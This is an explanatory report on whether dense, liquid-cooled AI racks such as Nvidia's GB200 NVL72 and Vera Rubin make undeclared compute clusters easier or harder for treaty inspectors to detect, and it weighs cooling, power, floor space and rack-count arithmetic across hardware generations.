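# Dense, liquid-cooled AI racks and the detection of covert computing clusters

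## The question and the two opposed arguments

A covert cluster is a group of AI chips that a party to an international agreement runs without declaring it. No agreement yet forbids such clusters. Researchers have drafted several that would, but these would be of little use unless inspectors could find the clusters. The hardware inspectors would look for changed in 2024, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced its Blackwell generation. The most capable AI systems now come as whole racks that draw about 120 kW and need liquid cooling. Racks of earlier servers drew a third of that or less, and air could cool them. One view is that denser hardware is easier to hide because it fits into a smaller building. The opposite view is that its cooling, power supply and special parts make it easier to detect.

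### The machines

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly many multiplications done at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Manufacturers mount several accelerators in a server. The standard server of the H100 generation, which came before Blackwell, holds eight. Operators stack servers in a steel frame called a rack, which is a little over 2 meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A data center is a building that houses racks and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links.

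Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system, meaning its 72 GPUs fill one rack and work as a single machine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the rack's power draw at over 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work.

Chips differ in speed, so an inspector learns little from counting them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. A Blackwell GPU equals a little over two H100e. Some authors count 16-bit operations instead, which gives the same ratio because both generations run 8-bit arithmetic at twice the 16-bit rate.

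### What states would declare, and why inspectors would still search

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would require every state to gather all clusters above 16 H100e into declared facilities within 120 days. By the same deadline, each state would hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and prior approval. A single NVL72 rack, which the draft lists among its examples, exceeds the threshold several times over.

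Other proposed agreements have different requirements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their computing, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. An essay in War on the Rocks uses an agreement under which the two countries declare large training runs in advance as its test case.

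None of this is in force as of early December 2026, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their text does not exist. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). That same month, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,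 2026), but this falls far short of a register of chips.

Even if the register existed, it would list only what each state chose to declare. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, therefore divides the inspectors' job into checking correctness, meaning that declared chips do what their owner declared, and completeness, meaning that the declarations include every chip that matters. Cameras and audits inside known facilities help inspectors check correctness but do not detect undeclared facilities. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make a similar distinction and list hidden data centers as a separate verification problem.

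Many AI chips could escape tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It adds that much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but that on the order of a million chips would stay unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, estimating that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. On a stock of 20.2 million, the missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips.

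Customer records and factory inspections would close most of that gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because they expect such sites to be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors controlled every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to search only once, at the start, for chips made earlier. The search for buildings is therefore a second line of defense, for whatever the records and inspections miss.

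Detection would also have to be quick. Gan models a pause in which both sides' installed computing keeps growing. In his illustrative numbers, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months of secret work to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, but less than six months if it starts two years in. In the second case, an inspector who took a year to find the cluster would find it too late.

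### Finding a site and confirming one

In this literature, a signature is an observable trace that helps to tell an AI cluster from other facilities, such as a row of large cooling units, a warm roof or a flat electricity bill. Its reference class is the set of legitimate facilities that show the same trace. An inspector must pick out the covert cluster from among them, so a signature is more useful when its reference class is small.

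How rare a feature must be among innocent buildings depends on the task. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of the right size, one of which hides a cluster. Every such cluster has a certain kind of cooling unit, and so does one innocent building in a hundred. A search of the whole country for that unit returns the cluster along with about 1,000 hospitals, cold stores and factories. But if a defector has already narrowed the choice to two addresses, and only one has the unit on its roof, the unit is enough to identify the cluster.

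Most public work with satellite images starts from a known location. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look at a close-up of the OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, identify rectangular units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers, and feed the count into a model that estimates the site's IT power (the power drawn by the computing equipment alone). Koopmanschap and Barten explain that Epoch AI found candidates for its catalog of large data centers in public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and images. The catalog covers facilities with about 15% of the world's leading AI chips, though Epoch AI was aiming only at large sites. As quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, the group expects some data centers to be so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them, even though most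 owners were not hiding from an inspectorate.

Inspectors would have different tools for the two tasks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls satellite imagery and intelligence work unilateral because they need no help from the state under scrutiny. A site visit needs that state's help, but it can settle a suspicion far more firmly than a photograph can. Inspectors can make only a limited number of visits, so the traces have to narrow the list of candidate sites to a number they can handle.

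### Density, efficiency and total power

"Denser", "more efficient" and "more powerful" tend to run together in descriptions of new AI hardware. For concealment they have to stay apart.

Rack power density is the electric power one rack draws, in kilowatts. Computing per watt, or efficiency, is the computing capacity per unit of power, here in H100e per kilowatt. Total power is the power the whole cluster draws. It can mean IT power alone or facility power, which is IT power multiplied by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a factor above one that accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

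Write $C$ for the computing capacity of a cluster, $e$ for its efficiency and $d$ for its rack power density. Its IT power $P$ and its number of racks $N$ are then

$$P = \frac{C}{e}, \qquad N = \frac{P}{d} = \frac{C}{e\,d}.$$

Density appears in the formula for the number of racks and is absent from the formula for power. A small cluster in round, invented numbers makes the same point:

| Cluster | Racks | Power per rack | Computing per kW | IT power | Computing |
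|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loosely packed | 12 | 40 kW | 1 H100e | 480 kW | 480 H100e |
| B: A's chips, packed tightly | 4 | 120 kW | 1 H100e | 480 kW | 480 H100e |
| C: B with better chips | 4 | 120 kW | 1.5 H100e | 480 kW | 720 H100e |
| D: B with four more racks | 8 | 120 kW | 1 H100e | 960 kW | 960 H100e |

B differs from A only in density, from C only in efficiency, and from D only in total power. A, B and C would give the same reading on an electricity meter, and B and C would give the same rack count.

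Real products change several of these at once, which causes the confusion. Parshall's rated figures help separate them. An air-cooled server with eight H100s needs about 1.28 kW per H100e. An air-cooled server with eight Blackwell GPUs needs about 0.8 kW per H100e (about 14.3 kW for roughly 18 H100e), and a liquid-cooled server with four GB200 GPUs needs about 0.66 kW per H100e. So the air-cooled Blackwell server already has most of the efficiency gain between the first server and the last.

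### The small-building argument

The case that dense racks help a state to hide a cluster has three premises:

1. Denser racks mean fewer racks for the same computing.
2. Fewer racks need a smaller building.
3. A smaller building is harder to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that hardware progress lets the same amount of computing fit into smaller facilities, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

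Premise 1 assumes a fixed amount of computing, but a state could instead use denser racks to fit more computing into a hall of the same size. The premise also assumes that density is the cause of the smaller hall. By the formula above, better efficiency would reduce the number of racks too, even at 40 kW per rack.

Premise 2 concerns the whole site, including its pumps, transformers and cooling plant. The space a state saves by using denser racks depends on how much of the site the original racks and aisles occupied. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s, Parshall estimates at least 4,000 square meters for the accelerators and at least 1,000 for the cooling.

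Premise 3 rests on two mechanisms. A smaller building reveals less in satellite images, and there are more innocent buildings of its size that it could be mistaken for. Scher and colleagues offer a rough scale of difficulty: data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably are too, 1,000 is unclear, and below 100 it may become quite difficult. But this scale is based on chip count, and having fewer chips reduces floor area, electricity use, waste heat and staff, while density by itself would reduce only floor area. Even if the scale is right, the effect of density on detection depends on which of these the searchers were relying on.

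### The equipment argument

The opposite case also has three premises:

1. Dense racks need liquid cooling and a heavy power supply.
2. The cooling and the power supply leave traces outside the building or in purchase records.
3. Those traces are rare enough among innocent sites to single out a cluster.

Premise 1 is an engineering claim. In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, liquid flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries their heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU uses a pump and heat exchanger to transfer the heat to the building's water loop. The last step is heat rejection, which releases the heat from the site into the air, water or ground. Common equipment for this includes chillers, which use refrigeration; cooling towers, which evaporate water; and dry coolers, which blow air over warm pipes.

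Premise 2 covers both physical traces and paper records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that satellites could detect specialized cooling units and heat from the chips, that power consumption could reveal large clusters, and that customs data could show unusual movements of critical components. Scher and colleagues' draft defines "AI hardware" to include power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips, which would give inspectors a reason to track those purchases too. Parshall sees the need for special equipment as a reason to think that newer chips offer an evader little overall, since the most efficient designs require liquid cooling rather than ordinary air conditioning.

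Premise 3 again depends on what the liquid-cooled cluster is compared with. Koopmanschap and Barten call cooling infrastructure the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings, but an air-cooled cluster of the same total power must remove the same heat and also has outdoor machinery to do it. Density itself therefore makes a cluster easier to detect only if the liquid-cooled site shows something that the air-cooled one would not, or if its builders must buy something that the air-cooled one does not need.

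Both arguments can be right about the same rack. A state that buys dense hardware may get a common-looking building but also need an unusual cooling plant or order for parts. Its chances of hiding the cluster then depend on which of these the inspectors can check. The state could instead run older, air-cooled servers, but it would need more racks and pay more for electricity to do the same computing.

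## What a 120 kW rack needs in cooling and power

Dense racks need liquid cooling and a heavy power supply, as a short calculation shows. The equipment argument concludes from this that the building around them needs special plant. That conclusion is much weaker, because manufacturers now sell equipment that lets these racks run in buildings without a water loop or new wiring, although the building must still get rid of all the heat.

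### The Blackwell racks

A GB200 NVL72 consists mainly of flat metal trays. Supermicro, which builds the rack to Nvidia's design, lists 18 computing trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two general-purpose processors, and nine trays of switches that join the 72 GPUs into one machine. The rack is 2.24 meters tall, 0.6 meters wide and 1.07 meters deep. Eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current into low-voltage direct current. Each shelf can deliver 33 kW, but half are spares (a "4+4" arrangement), so the usable capacity is 132 kW. Supermicro gives an operating power of 125 to 135 kW.

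The GB300 NVL72 is the follow-up, with faster Blackwell Ultra GPUs in the same kind of rack. Published power figures for the two differ slightly. Nvidia uses 120 kW for a full rack, and a building design from equipment maker Vertiv allows up to 132 kW, as Data Center Dynamics reports. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a post on the Korean hardware blog valley.town, gives 120 to 140 kW for both. Some of the difference probably comes from mixing typical and maximum draw, and it matters little for cooling.

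At Parshall's figure of 1.28 kW per H100e, an air-cooled server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW. A rack of four such servers draws about 41 kW and supplies 32 H100e. An NVL72 supplies roughly 160 to 180 H100e, or about five times the computing for about three times the power. Only the threefold increase in power is density in the sense used here, and the rest of the gain in computing comes from better chips.

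### Vera Rubin and Kyber

Blackwell's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia says it is in full production. Supermicro began shipping its version in September, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

Nvidia has not published a power figure for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The circulating figures are about 190 kW in an economical setting and 230 kW at full performance, and Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, traces both to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Two other documents provide a rough check. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, close to Kuo's upper figure. Nvidia's specifications fit 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW site, which is 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW for every 72. Switches and other equipment share those 100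 MW, so the average rack in that design has to run somewhat below 180 kW. A range of 180 to 230 kW is therefore reasonable, and the cooling has to handle the top of that range.

Rubin also makes H100e harder to count, because the total depends on the numerical precision used. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin GPU performs 17.5 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations per second, against just under 2 quadrillion for an H100, so one rack equals about 640 H100e. In 16-bit operations, a Rubin GPU is only about four times as fast as an H100, and the same rack equals about 290 H100e. Rubin more than doubles Blackwell's computing per watt in 8-bit operations but hardly improves on it in 16-bit operations. An agreement that sets limits in H100e would now have to specify which precision it uses.

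A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026). If it has the same footprint as a GB200 rack, it puts a load of about 2.8 tonnes per square meter on the floor. A concrete slab on the ground can easily carry that, but an upper floor of an office building may not be able to. Supermicro checks floor ratings and access to the loading dock before it designs an installation.

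Some Rubin racks are already much denser than the NVL72. Supermicro offers a wider and taller rack for scientific computing that holds 144 Rubin GPUs, in groups of four, within 362 kW.

Nvidia's next step is a rack called Kyber, which mounts the computing trays vertically. In 2025 Nvidia showed a mock-up that would draw up to 600 kW and planned to ship it in the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. That figure still circulates but is probably out of date. Lockwood writes in his notes on the hardware that the version Nvidia displayed in 2026 seemed to have half the GPU density, and he leaves open whether it is now a 300 kW rack.

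The date is also in dispute. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* relays a July report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia cannot yet manufacture at scale the large circuit board that connects the rack's parts. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its product plans were unchanged. Either way, Kyber is not yet available, so a state that set up a covert cluster today would be choosing among racks of roughly 120 to 360 kW, or less dense ones.

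### From 54 volts to 800

Electric power is voltage times current. The power shelves in a Blackwell rack feed the trays at 54 volts through a busbar, a thick copper rail that runs up the back of the rack. At 120 kW the busbar carries about 2,200 amperes. At 230 kW it carries about 4,300, and at 1 MW it would carry 18,500. The heat a conductor gives off grows with the square of the current, so doubling a rack's power at the same voltage quadruples the heat unless the copper gets thicker.

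Nvidia puts the practical limit of this arrangement at around 200 kW. A 1 MW rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar, and its power shelves would occupy up to 64 standard height units, more than a whole rack has.

The industry has raised the limit slightly. Nvidia's latest open rack specification, MGX 1.2, supports racks of up to 250 kW and has a liquid-cooled 5,000-ampere busbar (Mitchell 2026, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*). At 54 volts, 5,000 amperes is 270 kW, which leaves little headroom above 250 kW.

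A higher voltage gets around this problem. At 800 volts of direct current, a 1 MW rack needs 1,250 amperes, about half of what a Blackwell rack draws today. In Nvidia's full design, equipment at the edge of the site converts the grid's 13,800-volt alternating current to 800 volts of direct current in one step and supplies it to the racks. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* explains that a converter beside each GPU in a Kyber rack then lowers the voltage by a factor of 64, to about 12 volts. The purpose of the change is to get more power into one rack. Nvidia expects it to improve end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%, so it has little effect on the total power a cluster draws.

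Nvidia plans to reach this design in stages, starting with existing buildings, although a site built to the final design would have unusual electrical equipment, which seems to favor the equipment argument. Tarre (2026), in *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*, describes a power rack, due in the second half of 2026, that stands in the row with the computing racks and supplies them with 800 volts without changes to the building's electrical system. It runs on the 415- or 480-volt alternating current that large buildings already distribute, according to StorageReview. A central unit for a whole row, up to 2 MW, should follow in 2027. The single-step converter comes last and is meant for new sites.

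Vera Rubin NVL72 racks do not need any of this yet. On a three-phase supply at 415 volts, a 130 kW Blackwell rack draws about 180 amperes per phase, which is a large but not unusual load for a medium-sized factory. Supplying many racks is harder. Eight of them draw more than 1 MW before cooling is included, and at that point the building's grid connection matters more than its internal wiring.

### Why air fails

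Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat, and a moving fluid has to carry the heat away. The amount it carries is

$$Q = \dot V \, c \, \Delta T,$$

where $Q$ is the heat in kilowatts, $\dot V$ the flow in cubic meters per second, $c$ the heat that one cubic meter of the fluid absorbs per degree of warming, and $\Delta T$ the number of degrees by which it warms on its way through. For water $c$ is about 4,180 kJ, and for air about 1.21 kJ. Volume for volume, water carries some 3,500 times as much heat.

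Cooling a 120 kW rack with water that warms by 10 K requires a flow of $120 / (4{,}180 \times 10)$, or 0.0029 cubic meters per second. That is about 170 liters a minute, which a pipe a few centimeters across can deliver. Cooling the same rack with air that warms by 15 K requires $120 / (1.21 \times 15)$, or about 6.6 cubic meters per second.

All of that air has to pass through the front of the rack, which measures about 1.3 square meters. Even if the front were completely open, the air would move at 5 meters per second. Trays, boards and cables block most of that area, and with a third of it open, the speed reaches 15 meters per second. The power the fans need grows with roughly the cube of the flow, so fans that used 2 kW in a 40 kW rack would need about 54 kW to push three times as much air through the same openings.

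An engineer could instead keep the airflow of a 40 kW rack and let the air warm by 45 K. Air entering at 25 °C would then leave at 70 °C, too hot to cool the chips near the outlet. To keep the outlet at the earlier 40 °C, the air would have to enter at −5 °C. Nvidia likewise says that the air in the hall would have to be below freezing or move at close to gale speed.

The table applies the formula to the racks described so far, with water warming by 10 K and air by 15 K.

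| Rack | GPUs | Power | Water needed | Air needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four air-cooled H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW | 59 L/min | 2.3 m³/s |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 120–140 kW | 170–200 L/min | 6.6–7.7 m³/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 180–230 kW | 260–330 L/min | 10–13 m³/s |
| 144-GPU Rubin rack for science | 144 | 362 kW | 520 L/min | 20 m³/s |
| Kyber, if it draws 300 kW | 144 | 300 kW | 430 L/min | 16 m³/s |

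Air cooling gets louder, more expensive and more awkward as rack density rises, but this arithmetic shows no sharp threshold at which it stops working. It is already difficult at 40 kW. Nobody sells an air-cooled rack of this kind at 120 kW, so the equipment argument is right that liquid inside the rack is a requirement.

However, the limit applies to each rack, not to the hall. If the same 120 kW is spread over four racks, each needs about 1.7 cubic meters of air per second, which ordinary server fans can supply. The hall still has to handle the total of 6.6 cubic meters per second.

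### The path of the heat

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant picks up heat as it flows through fine channels in cold plates, the metal plates on the chips. It enters each tray through a quick connector from a manifold, a vertical pipe that splits the flow among the trays, and a second manifold collects the warmed coolant. Nvidia's current systems use three parts water to one part propylene glycol, an antifreeze (Parker, 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*). This mixture absorbs slightly less heat than pure water, so actual flows would be a few percent higher than those in the table.

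The coolant flows from the manifold to the CDU, where thin metal walls separate it from the building's water. The separation keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the fine channels and limits how much liquid a leak can spill onto the electronics. Supermicro offers a 250 kW CDU that fits inside the rack and a 1.3 MW CDU that stands in the row and can serve about ten Blackwell racks. It also offers units of up to 1.8 MW for Rubin.

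The building loop carries the heat to the outdoor plant. Nvidia lists four common types of plant. Chillers work in any climate but use a lot of electricity. Evaporative systems such as cooling towers use less electricity but a lot of water, and they work poorly in humid air. Dry coolers need no refrigeration or water supply, but they can only cool the loop to slightly above the outdoor air temperature. A newer method pumps refrigerant to outdoor heat exchangers without the large compressors of a chiller.

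Liquid carries almost all the heat in a Blackwell rack, and the rest goes into the room air. Parker describes Rubin as the first generation with liquid cooling on every component and no fans, so earlier racks still rely partly on air. If air carried a tenth of the heat, a 130 kW rack would put 13 kW into the room. A hall full of GB200 racks therefore needs substantial air conditioning as well as a liquid loop, while one full of Rubin racks can mostly do without air conditioning.

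### Coolant at 45 °C

Nvidia specifies that coolant may enter a Vera Rubin rack at up to 45 °C. Parker reports that it leaves at about 55 °C and that the chips still run at full performance. Warm coolant is useful because it can release its heat to outdoor air.

Heat flows unaided only from warmer to cooler, and each heat exchanger between the chips and the outdoor air needs some temperature difference, called its approach. Nvidia cites a commercial CDU with an approach of 5 °C. With that unit, coolant at 45 °C requires building water at 40 °C. A dry cooler with an approach of 10 °C can supply that water whenever the outdoor air is at 30 °C or below. If the chips needed coolant at 25 °C, the building water would have to be at 20 °C, and the same dry cooler could supply it only when the air was at 10 °C or below. In most inhabited places, the air is warmer than that for a large part of the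 year, when a chiller or cooling tower would be needed instead.

With 45 °C coolant, a site in a cool climate can do without chillers. Parker contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix, Arizona, where summer air is regularly hotter than the building water would need to be. Warm places between these extremes may run chillers for only a few days a year. Ali Heydari, who directs data center cooling at Nvidia, estimates perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they are consistent with the temperatures.

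One percent of a year is about 88 hours. A commercial operator would install chillers for those hours because its customers pay for computing around the clock. The operator of a covert cluster could skip the chillers and slow the chips down during heat waves.

Water use can also fall, because a closed loop with dry coolers needs filling only once. Parker gives about 2.6 million gallons (nearly 10 million liters) per megawatt per year for a conventional site with cooling towers, or about 3,200 liters a day for one 120 kW rack. The order of magnitude is plausible, since removing a steady megawatt of heat by evaporation alone would take about 13 million liters a year.

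Warmer coolant also needs less heat-exchange surface outdoors. The heat that passes through a cooler's surface is

$$Q = U A \, \Delta T_m,$$

where $A$ is the area, $\Delta T_m$ the average temperature difference between the water and the air, and $U$ a constant that depends on the design and the fan speed. Suppose the air passing through the cooler averages 25 °C. Water that averages 35 °C is 10 °C warmer than the air, and water that averages 45 °C is 20 °C warmer. The second cooler can shed the same heat with half the surface.

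This saving applies when one dry cooler replaces another. The comparison with a chiller is less clear. A chiller's compressor heats the outdoor coil, which allows the coil to be compact, but it also adds to the heat that must be released. A chiller that uses 1 kW of electricity to move 4 kW of heat releases 150 kW outdoors for a 120 kW rack.

Coolant at 45 °C complicates the equipment argument. Liquid cooling adds equipment inside the hall, but with coolant this warm, a dense site can need less equipment outdoors than an air-cooled site of the same power. The air-cooled site has to supply its servers with fairly cool air all year, so it is more likely to need chillers or evaporation. The effect on the view from above depends on the type of cooler as well as its size.

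### Racks in buildings without a water loop

Many buildings that might hide a small cluster have no building loop for a CDU to connect to. Supermicro sells liquid-to-air units with capacities of 180 and 240 kW, which it recommends in its GB200 rack data sheet for facilities without a cooling tower or water supply. Each unit is essentially a large radiator with fans. Coolant circulates between the cold plates and the radiator in a closed circuit, and the fans blow the heat into the room. The smaller unit can cool one Blackwell rack, and the larger one has just enough capacity for a Rubin rack at 227 kW. Supermicro also offers liquid-to-air units for Rubin.

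Air can carry the heat away from a radiator beside the rack, though not from the rack itself, because the radiator has more room for airflow. For the same temperature rise, both need the same amount of air. Inside the rack, that air has to squeeze between boards and reach every hot chip before it has warmed too much. The radiator can have as much open area as its designer likes, and its air can get hotter because no chip sits in the stream. With coolant returning at 55 °C, room air could warm from 25 to 45 °C, and a 227 kW rack would then need about 9 cubic meters of air per second, compared with 12.5 for a 15 K rise.

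So dense racks don't need special pipes, pumps or cooling towers in the building. The radiator stands indoors and releases its heat into the room, and the air conditioning, or some other flow of air, has to remove all of it. Taking 100 W of cooling per square meter as a round figure for an office, one 130 kW rack needs as much air conditioning as a 1,300-square-meter office building. A supermarket or a small factory could perhaps cool one or two racks with its existing equipment, but ten would overwhelm it.

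If the coolant is warm enough for the radiator to work with room air at 30 °C or a little above, the operator may not need to chill the air and could instead pull outdoor air through the hall with large fans. This would require fans and wall or roof openings that can move at least 5 cubic meters of air per second for each Blackwell rack. Many warehouses and workshops have this kind of ventilation, but seldom this much for such a small floor area. Dust, humidity and noise would all be problems. Parker puts the noise of a conventional air-cooled hall at 85 decibels or more, and the radiator fans would bring back some of the noise that liquid cooling had removed.

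### Servers that need no liquid at all

A state can use Blackwell chips without liquid cooling. One air-cooled server with eight Blackwell GPUs amounts to roughly 18 H100e by Parshall's figures, which exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16. The server turns the 14.3 kW it draws into heat, which takes about 0.8 cubic meters of air per second to remove. Two of these servers in one rack draw 29 kW, well within what halls built for H100 servers can cool.

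Nine or ten of these servers match one NVL72. Together they draw between 129 and 143 kW, about the same as the dense rack or slightly more, so avoiding liquid cooling adds little to electricity use. The loss in performance is larger, because the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 exchange data as one machine, while the separate servers have to communicate over slower network links. The slower links may hardly matter for running many copies of a finished model, but they can matter for training a large one.

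This option disappears with Rubin. Supermicro describes the Vera Rubin platforms, including the small servers, as fully liquid-cooled "from this generation forward". *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, puts an eight-GPU Rubin server at about 24 kW and lists direct-to-chip cooling as required. It also notes that buyers can fill a rack with these servers gradually. A rack holding just one draws about 24 kW, no more than an older air-cooled rack, but still needs liquid cooling. The head of the cooling company Motivair, quoted by Parker, explains that the power of each chip made liquid mandatory. From Rubin onward, liquid cooling therefore indicates recent chips but no longer implies a dense rack. Supermicro sells a liquid-to-air unit for the eight-GPU server too, so the building can still do without a water loop.

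The table compares the demands on the building for 1,000 H100e of Blackwell hardware, assuming the cooling air warms by 15 K.

| Hardware | Racks | Heat | What the hall needs | How the heat leaves the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled eight-GPU servers, two to a rack | 28 | 800 kW | 44 m³/s of cool air | Air conditioning or direct ventilation |
| NVL72 with liquid-to-air units | 6 | 780 kW | A radiator per rack and 43 m³/s of air | Air conditioning or direct ventilation |
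| NVL72 on a building loop | 6 | 780 kW | Pipes, CDUs and some air conditioning | Dry coolers, cooling towers or chillers |

At this size, the building has to reject about 800 kW of heat whichever hardware the operator installs in the hall. By the office figure above, that is enough air conditioning for 8,000 square meters of office space. Few ordinary buildings have that much spare cooling capacity, so the operator would have to add outdoor equipment or large ventilation openings even for the air-cooled servers.

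## Whether denser racks make a cluster smaller

Denser racks shrink the computer hall but not the cooling and electrical plant beside it. In most existing buildings, the power supply runs out long before the floor space does.

### The same cluster on three generations of hardware

A cluster of 100,000 H100e built from Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers needs 12,500 servers. Nvidia (2023) recommends four servers per rack, so the cluster fills 3,125 racks. Nvidia also rates each server at 10.2 kW and notes that AI work keeps the servers at or near that power continuously, so together they draw 127.5 MW.

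Nvidia rates the GB200 NVL72 rack at 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, half of which, 360 quadrillion, is the rate for dense operations. SemiAnalysis lists 5 quadrillion dense operations per GPU, which gives the same total. Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists 32 quadrillion for eight H100s, or about 2 quadrillion dense operations each after the same halving. Epoch AI uses the unrounded value of 1.979 quadrillion. Dividing 360 by 1.979 gives 182 H100e per rack, so the cluster needs 550 racks, which draw 66 MW at 120 kW each. Nvidia lists the same 8-bit rating for the newer GB300 rack, so the cluster would need just as many of those.

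The table adds Vera Rubin, with its computing counted in both 8-bit and 16-bit operations.

| | H100 servers | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin, 8-bit count | Vera Rubin, 16-bit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per rack | 32 | 182 | about 640 | about 290 |
| Power per rack | 40.8 kW | 120 kW | 180–230 kW | 180–230 kW |
| Racks | 3,125 | 550 | about 157 | about 345 |
| Power of all racks | 128 MW | 66 MW | 28–36 MW | 62–79 MW |

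Moving from the H100 to the GB200 reduces the number of racks by a factor of 5.7 and the power by a factor of 1.9. Density accounts for a factor of 2.9 of the reduction in racks, and efficiency accounts for the rest. If an operator spread the same Blackwell chips over racks of 40.8 kW, the cluster would take about 1,620 racks and still draw 66 MW.

In Nvidia's guide for H100 data centers, rack density can change without changing the number of servers or their total power. A customer with weak cooling can put one or two servers in a rack instead of four. A block of 32 servers draws 326.4 kW whether it fills 32, 16 or 8 racks.

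It is unclear which Rubin column would apply under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The draft defines an H100e either as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or by a measure that multiplies operations per second by their length in bits. Both definitions give 182 H100e for a GB200 rack. For a Rubin rack, the first gives the 16-bit count, while the second, applied to 8-bit operations, gives the much higher 8-bit count. A state declaring Rubin racks would presumably prefer the first definition.

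### What the rack count leaves out

A cluster also needs racks for network switches, storage and management, and dense hardware needs more of them per computing rack. Nvidia's H100 design adds two such racks for every eight computing racks. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* has 48 GB200 racks, 48 support racks of 14 kW each, and 12 racks that hold only cabling. Scaled up to 100,000 H100e, these designs need about 3,900 racks for the H100 cluster and about 1,240 for the GB200 cluster. With the extra racks included, the reduction in rack count is about threefold instead of nearly sixfold. A covert operator might manage with less storage but would still need space for the switches.

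Support equipment also raises the power. Nvidia's parts list for a full H100 system of 127 servers works out at about 1.42 kW per H100e, or 142 MW for the example cluster. For the GB200, Vertiv's design draws 6.9 MW for 48 racks, and Nvidia (2025) allows 1.2 MW for a unit of eight racks. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025) also fits 48 racks into one hall, as three clusters of 1,152 GPUs each. Scaled up to the example cluster, the three designs need 79, 82 and 85 MW respectively. So 66 MW is right for the computing racks alone, and a working cluster needs about a quarter more.

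Epoch AI by default adds another 40% at peak for cooling and electrical losses at sites not run by the largest cloud companies. The GB200 cluster would then draw roughly 115 MW from the grid, a little over three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for one building at Abilene.

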